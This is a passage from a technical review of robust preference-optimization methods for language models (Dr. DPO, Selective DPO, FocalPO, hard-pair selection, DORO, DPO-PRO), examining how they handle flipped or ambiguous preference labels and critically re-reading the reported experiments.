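Dr. DPO also has the drawback of ROPO's added term, in that its optimum assigns 100% probability to the majority's choice, however narrow the majority. ROPO's DPO term moderates this, but Dr. DPO has no such term, so only limits on training and on what the model can represent prevent complete certainty.

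When β′ is above 1, the best probability is less than 100%, and its odds are the odds of the label majority raised to the power β′/(β′ − 1). At β′ = 2, the power is 2, so a 60% majority gives a best probability of 69% and a 90% majority gives 99%.

Below 1, training can amplify a mistake. Let q be the fraction of labels that favor A and p the model's probability for A. At β′ = 0.5, the average push toward A is proportional to

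p(1 − p)[qp − (1 − q)(1 − p)]

which is negative whenever p is below 1 − q. If 60% of the labels favor A but the model has learned from other pairs to give A less than a 40% chance, training moves it further toward B, against the majority. At β′ = 1 the average push always favors the majority.

Random flips make this failure easier. With 40% of labels flipped, only 58% of labels favor a response that 90% of raters prefer, so training lowers the model's probability for that response further once it falls below 42%. All margins start at zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50%, so the failure occurs only if training on other pairs pushes the probability below that threshold. Wu and colleagues report that smaller values of β′ worked better as the number of flips increased, and they recommend 1 as a default.

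### The effect of mini-batches

The published pseudocode averages exp(−l/β′) over each batch, not over the full dataset. The logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms, so the objective depends on the batch size. With a single pair per batch, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and Dr. DPO reduces to plain DPO for any β′.

Splitting the four-pair example into two batches of two makes each pair's weight depend only on how it compares with its partner. At β′ = 1, the pair at −2 then has a share of 19% to 24%, depending on its partner, compared with 18% in one batch of four and 52% in four batches of one.

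Batch size also affects how far the model exaggerates a preference. Suppose every pair in a batch is a separate label on the same comparison, and 60% of raters prefer A. At β′ = 1, the probability for A that minimizes the average loss is 60% with one label per batch, 69% with two, 85% with four and practically 100% with 64, the batch size Wu and colleagues give for fine-tuning. Dr. DPO with large batches therefore behaves almost like ROPO's added term. A developer who splits a batch across several processors and averages on each one separately weakens the method without changing β′.

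### Accuracy with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on the roughly 170,000 dialogues of Anthropic-HH. They ran one pass of supervised fine-tuning, then one pass with a preference loss, using β = 0.1. They randomly flipped up to 40% of the training labels. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the implicit reward agrees with the dataset's label. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen response.

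| Measure | Labels flipped | Plain DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 63.63% | 64.37% | 66.22% |
| Accuracy | 10% | 62.27% | 62.72% | 65.38% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 61.28% | 62.53% | 64.19% |
| Accuracy | 30% | 58.54% | 60.56% | 62.65% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 55.23% | 57.11% | 58.83% |
| Win rate | 0% | 54.36% | 52.15% | 56.67% |
| Win rate | 40% | 49.00% | 53.54% | 61.65% |

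Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy at every noise level. Plain DPO and Dr. DPO both give every pair an initial weight of 0.5, so a larger initial step does not explain Dr. DPO's lead over plain DPO, though it might explain rDPO's. But added flips hurt the two methods almost equally. As they rise from 0% to 40%, accuracy falls by 8.4 points for DPO and 7.4 for Dr. DPO. Most of Dr. DPO's lead is therefore present without added flips, since it is 2.6 points at 0% and 3.6 at 40%.

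Dr. DPO's lead when no flips are added could come from mislabeled or ambiguous pairs in the original data, or from a benefit unrelated to noise. The noise-tolerance result concerns unlimited data, so the decline with added flips does not contradict it. With a fixed number of pairs, each flip reduces the information in the labels about raters' preferences, and no reweighting can restore it.

The lead is much larger on the TL;DR summarization data, again without added label flips. Wu and colleagues compared win rates at several sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's choice of words is.

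| Sampling temperature | Plain DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.1% | 62.4% |
| 0.25 | 46.7% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 46.7% | 71.3% |
| 0.75 | 39.5% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 21.3% | 27.8% |

Dr. DPO's lead is 17 to 25 points at every temperature except the highest. ROPO led DPO by 16 and 22 points on the same dataset before any labels were flipped. Dr. DPO does not resample discarded prompts, so its lead probably comes from the loss. The similar size of the leads suggests that much of ROPO's also came from its added loss term and not from resampling. One possible reason for both leads is that the losses turn weak preferences into firm ones, which may suit summarization.

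In another test, meant to represent ambiguous data, Wu and colleagues masked or replaced 5% to 15% of the tokens in Anthropic-HH. Dr. DPO was more accurate than DPO in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Its lead on intact text was larger, at 2.6 points, so the corruption did not increase its advantage. Damaged text also differs from an ambiguous pair, whose responses raters can read easily.

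### Higher win rates with flipped labels

On Anthropic-HH, Dr. DPO's win rate is oddly higher after training with 40% of labels flipped (61.65%) than without added flips (56.67%). The paper's discussion mistakenly attributes the 56.67% to plain DPO, whose win rate was 54.36%, and presents the rise under noise as evidence of Dr. DPO's strength. Noise tolerance would explain an unchanged win rate, but it doesn't explain why flipped labels would improve the answers.

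The rise also appears in a second evaluation at a temperature of 0.7, where Dr. DPO goes from 53.62% to 56.71%. In the same evaluation, plain DPO barely changes, from 48.30% to 48.49%, and cDPO falls from 47.96% to 46.14%. IPO, which replaces the DPO loss with a squared error around a target margin, rises from 51.20% to 52.39%. The second evaluation makes it less likely that the rise came from chance in sampling, but if it reused the same trained models, it cannot rule out a lucky training run. The uncertainty also depends on the number of prompts. With 500 prompts, for example, the difference between two independent win rates near 60% would have a standard error of about 3 points, compared with the original gap of 5 points.

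Slower training is another possible explanation. At β′ = 1, random flips multiply the average push on each margin by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.2 at a flip rate of 40%. On movie reviews, Wu and colleagues observed that a model trained with plain DPO moves away from its reference model more slowly when labels are flipped. If one pass through the clean data moves the Dr. DPO model too far from its reference, flipped labels could act like early stopping. However, the same slowdown should have helped plain DPO, whose win rate fell by 5 points in the first evaluation. rDPO also improved slightly, even though it compensates for the slowdown on average.

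The win rate may also have risen because GPT-4's judgments differ from those of the original raters. If they do, a model that learns less from those raters can score higher with GPT-4. Over the same change from 0% to 40% flips, Dr. DPO's accuracy at predicting the dataset's labels fell from 66.22% to 58.83%. If the judgments differ, the win rate does not measure how well Dr. DPO recovers the preferences behind the flipped labels, and accuracy is the better guide.

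Results on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, agree with the others. GPT-4 compared answers from models trained on Anthropic-HH with those of plain DPO, with 0% and 40% of the labels flipped. Wu and colleagues report that Dr. DPO beat DPO at both noise levels, while IPO was slightly better than DPO without flips and worse with them. These comparisons are all between methods at the same noise level, so they leave open whether a Dr. DPO model trained on flipped labels beats one trained on the original labels. Several training runs at each noise level, evaluated at several points during training, could distinguish a lucky run from an effect of slower training.

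## Experiments that remove, flip or favor the hardest pairs

In most of the experiments so far, researchers flipped some labels themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. In an ordinary dataset nobody knows, and a high loss can have several causes. Researchers can learn more by removing, flipping or favoring the hardest pairs and seeing how the trained model changes. One team did best by dropping the hardest half of the data, another by training only on the hardest tenth. These results seem to conflict, but the teams also define a hard pair differently.

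### Selective DPO: dropping pairs with a high held-out loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some pairs are too difficult for a given model and make it worse, even when their labels are correct. To measure difficulty, they split the dataset in half at random, train a model on each half with plain DPO, and compute each model's held-out loss on the other half. They do this for three random splits and average each pair's three losses. A model cannot have memorized the label of a pair it has never seen, so a pair with a flipped label is more likely to keep a high loss under this measure than under the training loss that ROPO uses.

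To check that difficulty is a stable property, the team recorded when models learned each of 300 test pairs, defined as the step after which the pair's margin stayed above 0.4. The order in which pairs were learned was very consistent across four models and ten training subsets per model. It also correlated with held-out loss, at 0.92 to 0.93 for each model. The order is therefore not due to chance, but its consistency doesn't show why some pairs are learned late. The test labels were the same in every run, so a pair whose label contradicts the pattern in most other pairs would be learned last every time.

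When the team trained models on pairs sorted from easy to hard, performance dropped once training reached the hard ones. Training on the easy pairs alone worked about equally well in sorted and random order, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback. The table compares it with plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with its own, and on GSM8K, a set of math problems. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

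| Model | Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 48.8% |

The win rate rises by 16 points for Mistral and 10 for Llama, which the paper's abstract reports as a gain of "9–16%". Controlling for length reduces the gains to 12 and 7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer responses. They took the DPO results from another paper but tuned the learning rate for their own method. They also chose the 50% cutoff using win rates on the same 805 prompts, though with a different judge. The true advantage is therefore probably smaller.

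Dropping hard pairs also lowered GSM8K scores relative to plain DPO for all four models the team tested, and Mistral's score fell by half. Part of Mistral's drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. The team also notes that math questions are often among the hard pairs, so the filter removes them. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back up to 28.6%, so at least some of the added pairs were useful.

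### Why larger models can use more of the data

If some pairs are too difficult for a model, a more capable model should be able to learn from more of them. Gao and colleagues tested this with three sizes of Qwen-2.5 on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a curated dataset of about 7,000 pairs. They trained each model on the pairs in order from easy to hard and fitted a parabola to the win rates. The fitted curve peaked after 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

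This is good evidence that some pairs are hard for the smallest model because of its limited ability. It is weaker evidence that limited ability explains the last 19%, which did not help even the largest model. A larger model should also be better at separating correct labels from flipped ones. If 19% of the labels were wrong and the 14B model ranked all of them last, its peak would also come at 81%.

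The share of data used in a sorted run is also the share of training completed, so the peaks could differ because the models learn at different speeds. But when the team changed the learning rate for Mistral-7B, the decline neither disappeared nor came later, which counts against this explanation.

### What the flip test can detect

Gao and colleagues also tested whether mislabeling explains the harm. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in the Argilla dataset and trained Mistral-7B on the result. Performance still dropped, and they concluded that label noise is not the main cause.

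Reversing every label in a group of pairs is a weak test for mislabeling, because it improves the labels overall only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% of the labels on 2,800 hard pairs are wrong, reversing them all corrects 840 errors but introduces 1,960 new ones.

A failed flip test therefore rules out errors in a large majority of the hardest 40% of pairs, but not in a substantial minority. If 20% of all labels were wrong and all of them were in the reversed group, half of that group would be mislabeled, and reversing it would leave the number of errors unchanged. The test could not have detected an overall error rate of 20% or less, and 20% is the lower end of the range that papers on preference noise often cite.

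The choice of dataset makes a negative result even more likely. Gao and colleagues ran the flip test only on the Argilla data, which they describe as high-quality. They note that UltraFeedback contains mislabeled examples, and they found that hard pairs did more damage there, as they would if mislabeling were part of the problem.

The paper's examples from the Argilla pairs suggest a mixture of causes. Around the 60th percentile of held-out loss, where performance starts to decline, the example labels are correct but the tasks are demanding, such as adding an eight-digit number to a 15-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. The paper classes two of the three pairs with the highest loss as mislabeled. In one of these, the prompt asks whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from a text. The chosen response is a gushing, childlike monologue, and the rejected one is "Yes."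 In the easiest pairs, the plain answer is chosen and the gushing one is rejected, so a model that has learned to prefer plain answers will contradict this label. Three examples per level are too few to show how common such errors are.

A more selective correction on UltraFeedback provides better evidence that mislabeling is not the whole explanation. Reversing only the labels that conflicted with the ArmoRM reward model's scores raised the win rate by 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama. If wrong labels caused most of the harm and ArmoRM could identify them, the gain should have been much larger. Label smoothing with an assumed flip rate of 40% did not help much either, but this is weak evidence about the labels because smoothing does not single out the ones that conflict with ArmoRM's scores.

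Reversing the labels on the hardest 5% of pairs, then the next 5%, and so on would be more informative than reversing 40% at once. If labeling errors are concentrated among the very hardest pairs, reversing the first group or two would improve results.

### FocalPO: a small shift toward correctly ranked pairs

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changes the weights of hard pairs without removing any. It builds on an earlier finding that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model misranks, even though DPO gives those pairs the largest weights. *FocalPO* defines a hard pair as one with a negative margin under the current model, so a pair can stop being hard during training, even if the model has only memorized it.

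Their loss multiplies the DPO loss by a power of the probability that the model gives to the label, p = σ(m):

−p^γ log p

Differentiating gives the gradient weight

s × p^γ × (1 + γ log p)

The FocalPO paper also compares its method with a version that emphasizes misranked pairs by using the factor (1 − p)^γ instead. FocalPO did better than plain DPO, and the opposite version did worse. However, γ was 0.05 for FocalPO and 1 for the opposite version. The four-pair example shows how different the two changes are.

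| Margin m | Share under plain DPO | Share under FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | Share with misranked pairs emphasized, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3% | 3% | 0.3% |
| +1 | 16% | 18% | 9% |
| 0 | 29% | 31% | 27% |
| −2 | 52% | 48% | 64% |

FocalPO lowers the share of the pair at −2 by 4 points, while the opposite version raises it by 12, a change about three times as large. The experiment therefore shows that this particular emphasis on misranked pairs did harm, but not that a mild one would. Using γ = 0.05 in both versions would not have made the comparison fair, because the factor (1 − p)^0.05 leaves the pair's share at 52%.

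By the formula, FocalPO's weight at γ = 0.05 peaks at a margin of about −2.2, where the model gives the label only a 10% probability. Liu and colleagues instead write that pairs with margins close to zero get the highest weight. FocalPO is a very mild form of optimistic reweighting, with almost the same weights as Dr. DPO at β′ = 10 when all the pairs are in one batch.

The reported gains are surprisingly large given how little the weights change. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 48.2% to 54.7%, and the raw win rate rose from 47.5% to 49.8%. With Mistral-7B, the corresponding gains were 1.9 and 1.5 points. A win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so only the 6.5-point gain is clearly larger than the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Repeated training runs would show whether that gain came from the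 new weights or from ordinary variation between runs.

### Training only on the hardest tenth

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) takes the opposite approach to Selective DPO. It computes each pair's margin under a separate model already trained on preferences, and keeps the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, which are also those with the highest DPO loss under that model.

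Their theoretical argument is about pairs with margins near zero, on which the model is undecided, and they call negative margins undesirable. They say that the gradient weight is greatest at a margin of zero, although it in fact keeps rising toward 1 as the margin becomes more negative. But their ranking uses the signed margin instead of its absolute value, so it first selects the pairs whose labels the separate model contradicts most strongly. If that model contradicts more than 10% of a dataset's labels, it contradicts the label of every pair in the selected tenth. This is likely, since the models in the Dr. DPO experiments contradicted at least a third of the test labels in Anthropic-HH.

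Qi and colleagues used each selection to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the Llama model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench.

| Dataset | Win rate, hardest 10% | Win rate, random 10% | Win rate, all data | Accuracy, hardest 10% | Accuracy, random 10% | Accuracy, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
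| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

Training a reward model on only the hardest tenth of pairs tests the labels better than reversing 40% of them does. If most labels in that tenth were wrong, the model should learn to prefer worse responses and score below 50%. Instead, accuracy was between 71% and 76%, and always higher than after training on a random tenth. Most labels in the hardest tenth are therefore probably right, or at least the wrong ones do not all lead the model to the same mistake.

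Some of the hardest pairs also seem to teach distinctions that are rare in the rest of the data. On RewardBench's harder chat comparisons, the reward model trained on the hardest tenth of Skywork scored 77.9%, compared with 68.9% for the full dataset and 64.3% for a random tenth. On the reasoning comparisons, it scored 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the full dataset and 63.4% for a random tenth, so the loss there came mostly from using less data.

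The very hardest pairs seem less useful for training. On SHP, accuracy was 62.8% with the hardest 5% of pairs, about 71% with the hardest 10% to 20%, and 70% with all of them. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and a tenth of UltraFeedback, about 6,000 pairs, gave 73.3%. Mislabeled pairs among the hardest 5% would explain it, and would fit what Gao and colleagues found when they read the pairs with the highest loss. Qi and colleagues do not report results for a random 5% of SHP, which would have been a useful comparison.

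Response length explains part of the benefit of selection. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so long responses tend to produce the largest gaps in both directions. On Skywork, a reward model trained on the longest tenth of the pairs reached 73.0%. Its gain over a model trained on a random tenth was about a quarter of the gain from training on the hardest tenth.

The language models improved much less than the reward models. The hardest tenth beat the random tenth on every dataset, but by only 0.9 to 1.3 points, which is less than the standard error of a single win rate near 18% (about 1.4 points). A random tenth also beat the full dataset in four of eight comparisons (raw and length-controlled win rates on four datasets), so beating the full dataset is not strong evidence for hard pairs. Training on less data seems to have helped in some cases regardless of which pairs remained.

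Qi and colleagues also compare their selection method with one they call SDPO, which they attribute to Gao and colleagues. SDPO does worse in all eight comparisons, but this is not a fair test of dropping the hardest half of the pairs. Qi and colleagues describe SDPO as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Selective DPO uses held-out loss and no reward model. Qi and colleagues also limit SDPO to 10% of the data, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few easy pairs lowers performance.

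### Near-ties: keeping the response but not the comparison

In many preference datasets, a language model judge scores each response. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair difficult when the two scores are close. This measure identifies near-ties, many of which are probably ambiguous, but it misses clear mistakes by the judge. The chosen response is always the one with the higher score, so a pair that the judge ranked wrongly by a wide margin counts as easy.

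The team drew 5,000 pairs each from three parts of UltraFeedback with large, medium and small score differences. Llama-3-8B did best after DPO on the pairs with large differences and worst on those with small ones. Near-ties can cause harm even when labeled correctly. DPO trains the model only to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected response's falls faster. Pang and colleagues suggest this is more likely when the responses are similar.

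They also trained models on 2,000 pairs in which the judge had given both responses exactly the same score, so the preference labels were arbitrary. This training lowered Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.2% to between 6% and 8%, but raised Mistral's from 1.2% to about 2%.

MixDPO first runs DPO on the clearer pairs, in order from the largest score difference to the smallest. It then uses the 7,387 pairs with a difference below 0.5 for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and ignores the rejected ones. When two responses are about equally good, imitating either is reasonable, so a flipped label does little damage. The experiment therefore tests whether the text of near-ties is useful for training, but it doesn't test whether comparing the two responses is useful.

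| Method, with Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| Selective DPO | 30.4% | 8.9% |
| MixDPO, differences below 0.5 | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| MixDPO, differences below 1 | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| MixDPO, differences below 1.5 | 2.6% | 3.8% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard, another set of prompts, it scored lower than plain DPO (16.6% versus 20.4%). MixDPO's results also depend heavily on the cutoff. At 1.5, half of the pairs go to supervised fine-tuning and the win rate drops below that of the model before preference training.

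Pang and colleagues compared fine-tuning on the near-ties with discarding them. They report that fine-tuning clearly raised the length-controlled win rate but slightly lowered the raw win rate, which suggests that it mainly counteracted DPO's tendency toward long answers. Fine-tuning on an equal number of chosen responses from easy pairs would show whether the near-ties help more than other examples would. In the closest test, fine-tuning used the next-hardest tenth of pairs and DPO trained on the near-ties in its place. The length-controlled win rate fell to 8.7%, but because both stages changed, it is unclear which change caused the drop.

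Selective DPO did less well in Pang and colleagues' experiments than in its original paper. Across five combinations of model and dataset, it beat plain DPO on length-controlled win rate in only two and on raw win rate in three. Its raw win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was just 1.1%, probably because the training run failed. The experiments used a newer judge, GPT-4.1, so the results are not directly comparable with the original ones, but they add to the doubts about how much of the original gain came from longer answers.

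### Active selection in online DPO

In online DPO, the model being trained writes the responses and a judge labels them during training, so selection happens before labeling. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a method that first picks the prompts for which the model's answers are most uncertain. From these prompts' candidate pairs, it then picks those with the largest absolute difference in implicit reward.

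These pairs are not hard in any of the earlier senses. Suppose the difference in reward is 2. If the judge agrees with the model's ranking, the margin is +2 and the weight is 0.12. If the judge disagrees, the margin is −2 and the weight is 0.88. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the judge agrees 88% of the time and the average weight is 0.21, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no difference in reward. The method therefore mostly selects pairs from which the model learns little, unless the model is often confident and wrong.

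It is thus not very surprising that the method had no consistent advantage over random selection. Oh and colleagues tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The one clear benefit was stability in a small model. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with one of the judges, its accuracy on standard benchmarks did not fall with active selection, but fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection, with large differences between runs.

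The experiments also show that win rates, which most of the evidence about hard pairs depends on, can be misleading. With a weak judge, some models won more than 70% of comparisons while losing over 10 points of benchmark accuracy. A method that drops or favors hard pairs could also raise the win rate by exploiting the judge's preferences.

### Which conflicts remain

The selection rules do not pick out the same pairs, so some of the findings are compatible.

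| Source | Selection rule | Pairs it tends to find |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High loss under models trained on other pairs | Flipped labels, rare preferences, tasks beyond the model |
| Liu and colleagues | Negative margin under the current model | The same kinds, until the model memorizes them |
| Qi and colleagues | Lowest margin under a separate trained model | Labels that this model contradicts, especially on long responses |
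| Pang and colleagues | Small difference between a judge's scores | Near-ties |
| Oh and colleagues | Large absolute difference in implicit reward before labeling | Mostly easy pairs, with some very hard ones |

Papers disagree on how closely score differences and held-out loss correlate. Gao and colleagues found that the score differences of easy and hard pairs overlapped heavily, while Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation. Either way, a near-tie, where the two responses score almost equally, differs from a pair whose label is firmly contradicted. A developer could fine-tune on near-ties and also drop the pairs with the highest held-out loss without contradicting either paper. The results on active selection don't conflict with the others because they concern a different kind of pair.

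Gao and colleagues drop the hardest half of their pairs, while Qi and colleagues train only on the hardest tenth, even though both use UltraFeedback and rank pairs by what amounts to DPO loss. The difference may come from the models. Qi and colleagues trained a newer model, which may be able to learn from pairs that were too difficult for Mistral-7B, and they ranked the pairs with a fully trained model instead of copies trained on half the data. Weak baselines may also have made both methods look better than they are. Settling the disagreement would require ranking one dataset once and training the same model on easy, medium, hard and random subsets of equal size.

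Results also conflict on whether to give misranked pairs more weight. In the FocalPO experiments, Liu and colleagues found that emphasizing these pairs made the model worse than plain DPO, but KLDPO, which emphasizes them far more strongly, did better than plain DPO. Both experiments included Llama models and labels from ArmoRM, so different labelers are unlikely to explain the conflict. The evaluations differed, however. FocalPO's comparison used judged chat answers, while KLDPO's largest gains were in mathematics and instruction following. Selective DPO, which removes hard pairs, improved chat win rates and lowered math scores. Hard pairs may therefore help with some abilities while making chat answers less appealing to a judge, but no experiment has yet measured both effects with the same model and data.

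## Methods that try to serve both aims

A preference dataset can contain both flipped labels and correct labels from a rare kind of user. Raising the weight of hard pairs amplifies the errors, while lowering it neglects the rare users. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, separate the two problems by when they occur. Contamination corrupts some of the data before training, and distribution shift occurs afterwards, when the model meets conditions that differ from the clean data. They propose that a method meant to handle both should reduce to ordinary worst-case training when there is no contamination, and to ordinary learning from contaminated data when there is no shift.

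### DORO: discarding the highest losses before taking the worst case

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, combined optimistic and worst-case reweighting for classification. They wanted classifiers that work for every group in a population, even when the training data do not record group membership. At each training step, DORO computes the losses in a batch, discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses, and trains on the worst-case reweighting of the rest.

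In the simplest version, the worst case is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the highest share α of the remaining losses. The algorithm finds it by minimizing the following expression over a threshold η:

η + (1/α) × mean of max(l − η, 0)

At the minimum, a share α of the remaining losses lies above η. A second version uses the chi-squared divergence and weights each example by how far its loss exceeds the threshold. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes the discarding step as an "optimistic" layer on top of a worst-case objective. Setting ε = 0 leaves only the worst-case objective, while setting α = 1 leaves only the discarding step, which then works like ROPO's filter.

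The objective therefore has the right limits, but Li and colleagues point out that the theory covers only its exact minimizer. No one has proved that the published algorithm gets close to that minimizer.

In the four-pair example, the discarded pair is the one at −2. The table compares training on the worst two of all four pairs with training on the worst two of the remaining three. The percentages include DPO's own weighting.

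| Margin m | Plain DPO | Worst two of four | Worst two after discarding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| +1 | 16% | 0% | 35% |
| 0 | 29% | 36% | 65% |
| −2 | 52% | 64% | 0% |

The pair with a margin of zero, just below the cutoff, now has the most influence. This is right if the discarded label was flipped and the pair at zero is informative. But if the discarded label came from a rare kind of user and the pair at zero is ambiguous, DORO has discarded the useful pair and favored the uninformative one.

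### Evidence that outliers destabilize worst-case training

Zhai and colleagues first tested worst-case training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Worst-case training was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. They then trained an ordinary model and removed the 200 examples with the highest losses. They did this five times in total, which left 4,049 of the 5,049 training examples. On the reduced dataset, worst-case training was accurate and stable.

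Removing the hardest fifth of a dataset would make training smoother whether or not the removed examples were errors, so this result alone does not show that they were. More convincingly, when the team flipped 20% of the labels in the reduced dataset, ordinary training became only slightly worse, while the two worst-case methods again became inaccurate and unstable.

DORO improved on worst-case training in all three datasets tested. The task in CelebA is to recognize blond hair in photographs of faces, and the task in CivilComments is to recognize toxic online comments. The table shows each method's accuracy on its worst group.

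| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | DORO with CVaR | Chi-squared | DORO with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

The 95% confidence intervals for DORO and its worst-case counterpart do not overlap on COMPAS, or on CelebA when both use CVaR. The other gains are less certain. On CelebA, DORO with CVaR had an average accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 82.8% for CVaR alone and 95.0% for ordinary training.

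DORO trains without group labels, but these gains depend on using them to choose a model. Zhai and colleagues saved a model after each pass through the training data and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, DORO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, about the same as the 45.8% for ordinary training. A developer who cannot identify the rare group may therefore train a model that works well for that group but fail to select it.

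### When the discarded share contains the minority

The smallest group in CelebA is blond men, who make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.85%. DORO with the chi-squared divergence discarded 1% of each batch, or 4 images out of 400. An average batch contains 3.4 blond men, so the filter could in principle discard all of them. Worst-group accuracy was highest when DORO discarded 0.5% and fell when it discarded more. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that 0.5% is close to the dataset's real noise level, but accuracy would also fall if discarding more images removed the blond men.

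One of their proofs shows that no algorithm can avoid this problem entirely. Suppose model A has a loss of 2 on a tenth of the data and 0 on the rest, while model B has a loss of 0.5 on everything. If the tenth is a real minority, B is better, because the average loss on the worst fifth of the data is 1 under A and 0.5 under B. If the tenth consists of corrupted examples, A is better, because its loss on the clean data is 0 and B's is 0.5. The training data are identical in both cases, so any rule for choosing between A and B will, in one of them, pick the model whose loss is 0.5 higher.

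A filter would have to discard a much larger share of preference data than it did of CelebA. Zhai and colleagues advise setting ε no lower than the true noise level, and a common estimate of that level for preference data is 20%. In the earlier example, nine in ten users prefer detailed answers. If the model has not yet learned to recognize the other users from their prompts, and 20% of all labels are flipped, then the model contradicts 26% of the labels. Flipped majority labels make up 18% of the total, and correct minority labels make up 8%. If all the contradicted labels have the same loss, the filter cannot separate the flipped ones from the correct ones.

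The next table shows the share of weight on each kind of prompt that goes to correctly labeled pairs, before DPO applies its own weighting. "Worst half" means CVaR with α = 0.5.

| Training | Majority prompts | Minority prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80% | 80% |
| Worst half | 56% | 93% |
| Discard 20% | 95% | 48% |
| Discard 20%, then worst half | 89% | 67% |

Discarding a fifth of the pairs removes most of the flipped labels on majority prompts, but the remaining pairs on minority prompts then count slightly against the minority's preference. The worst-case step corrects only part of this, so DORO gives the minority less support than equal weights would. Unlike plain worst-case training, however, it doesn't undermine the majority. Combining the two steps works best when errors have clearly higher losses than rare preferences, or when the two groups differ enough in size to leave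 room for a cutoff between them.

Li and colleagues define the worst case by letting an adversary shift the examples' features by a limited average distance, without reweighting the examples or changing their labels. For logistic regression, this adds a penalty on the size of the parameters to the average loss. Their algorithm estimates the averages it needs with a method that resists corrupted data, and its error grows only with the square root of the corrupted share. In the simplified class of models used in DPO theory, DPO is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features, so the penalty would keep the trained model near its reference model. The error guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

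### DPO-PRO: a worst case over the labels alone

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* proposes DPO-PRO, which keeps the prompts and responses fixed and lets the adversary change only the preference probabilities. The argument for this restriction is that developers control how they collect prompts and generate responses, but collecting more data does not remove uncertainty about what people prefer.

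Take a prompt with two responses, A and B. Let q be the estimated probability that a rater prefers A, and let m be the model's margin for A over B. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

p L(m) + (1 − p) L(−m) = L(m) + (1 − p) m

because the losses for a label and its reverse differ by exactly the margin. Suppose the adversary may move p by at most δ from q. It always moves p against the model's ranking, so the worst-case loss is

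q L(m) + (1 − q) L(−m) + δ|m|

as long as q − δ and q + δ stay between 0 and 1. The adversary's only effect is a penalty on confidence. With δ = 0.1, a 90% preference becomes 80%, and any preference between 40% and 60% becomes a tie. ROPO and Dr. DPO do the opposite and exaggerate preferences.

KLDPO takes the worst case over pairs, and its weights grow without limit as a pair's loss grows. By contrast, an adversary that can only change p cannot move weight from one pair to another, and it never gives a pair a gradient weight above 1.

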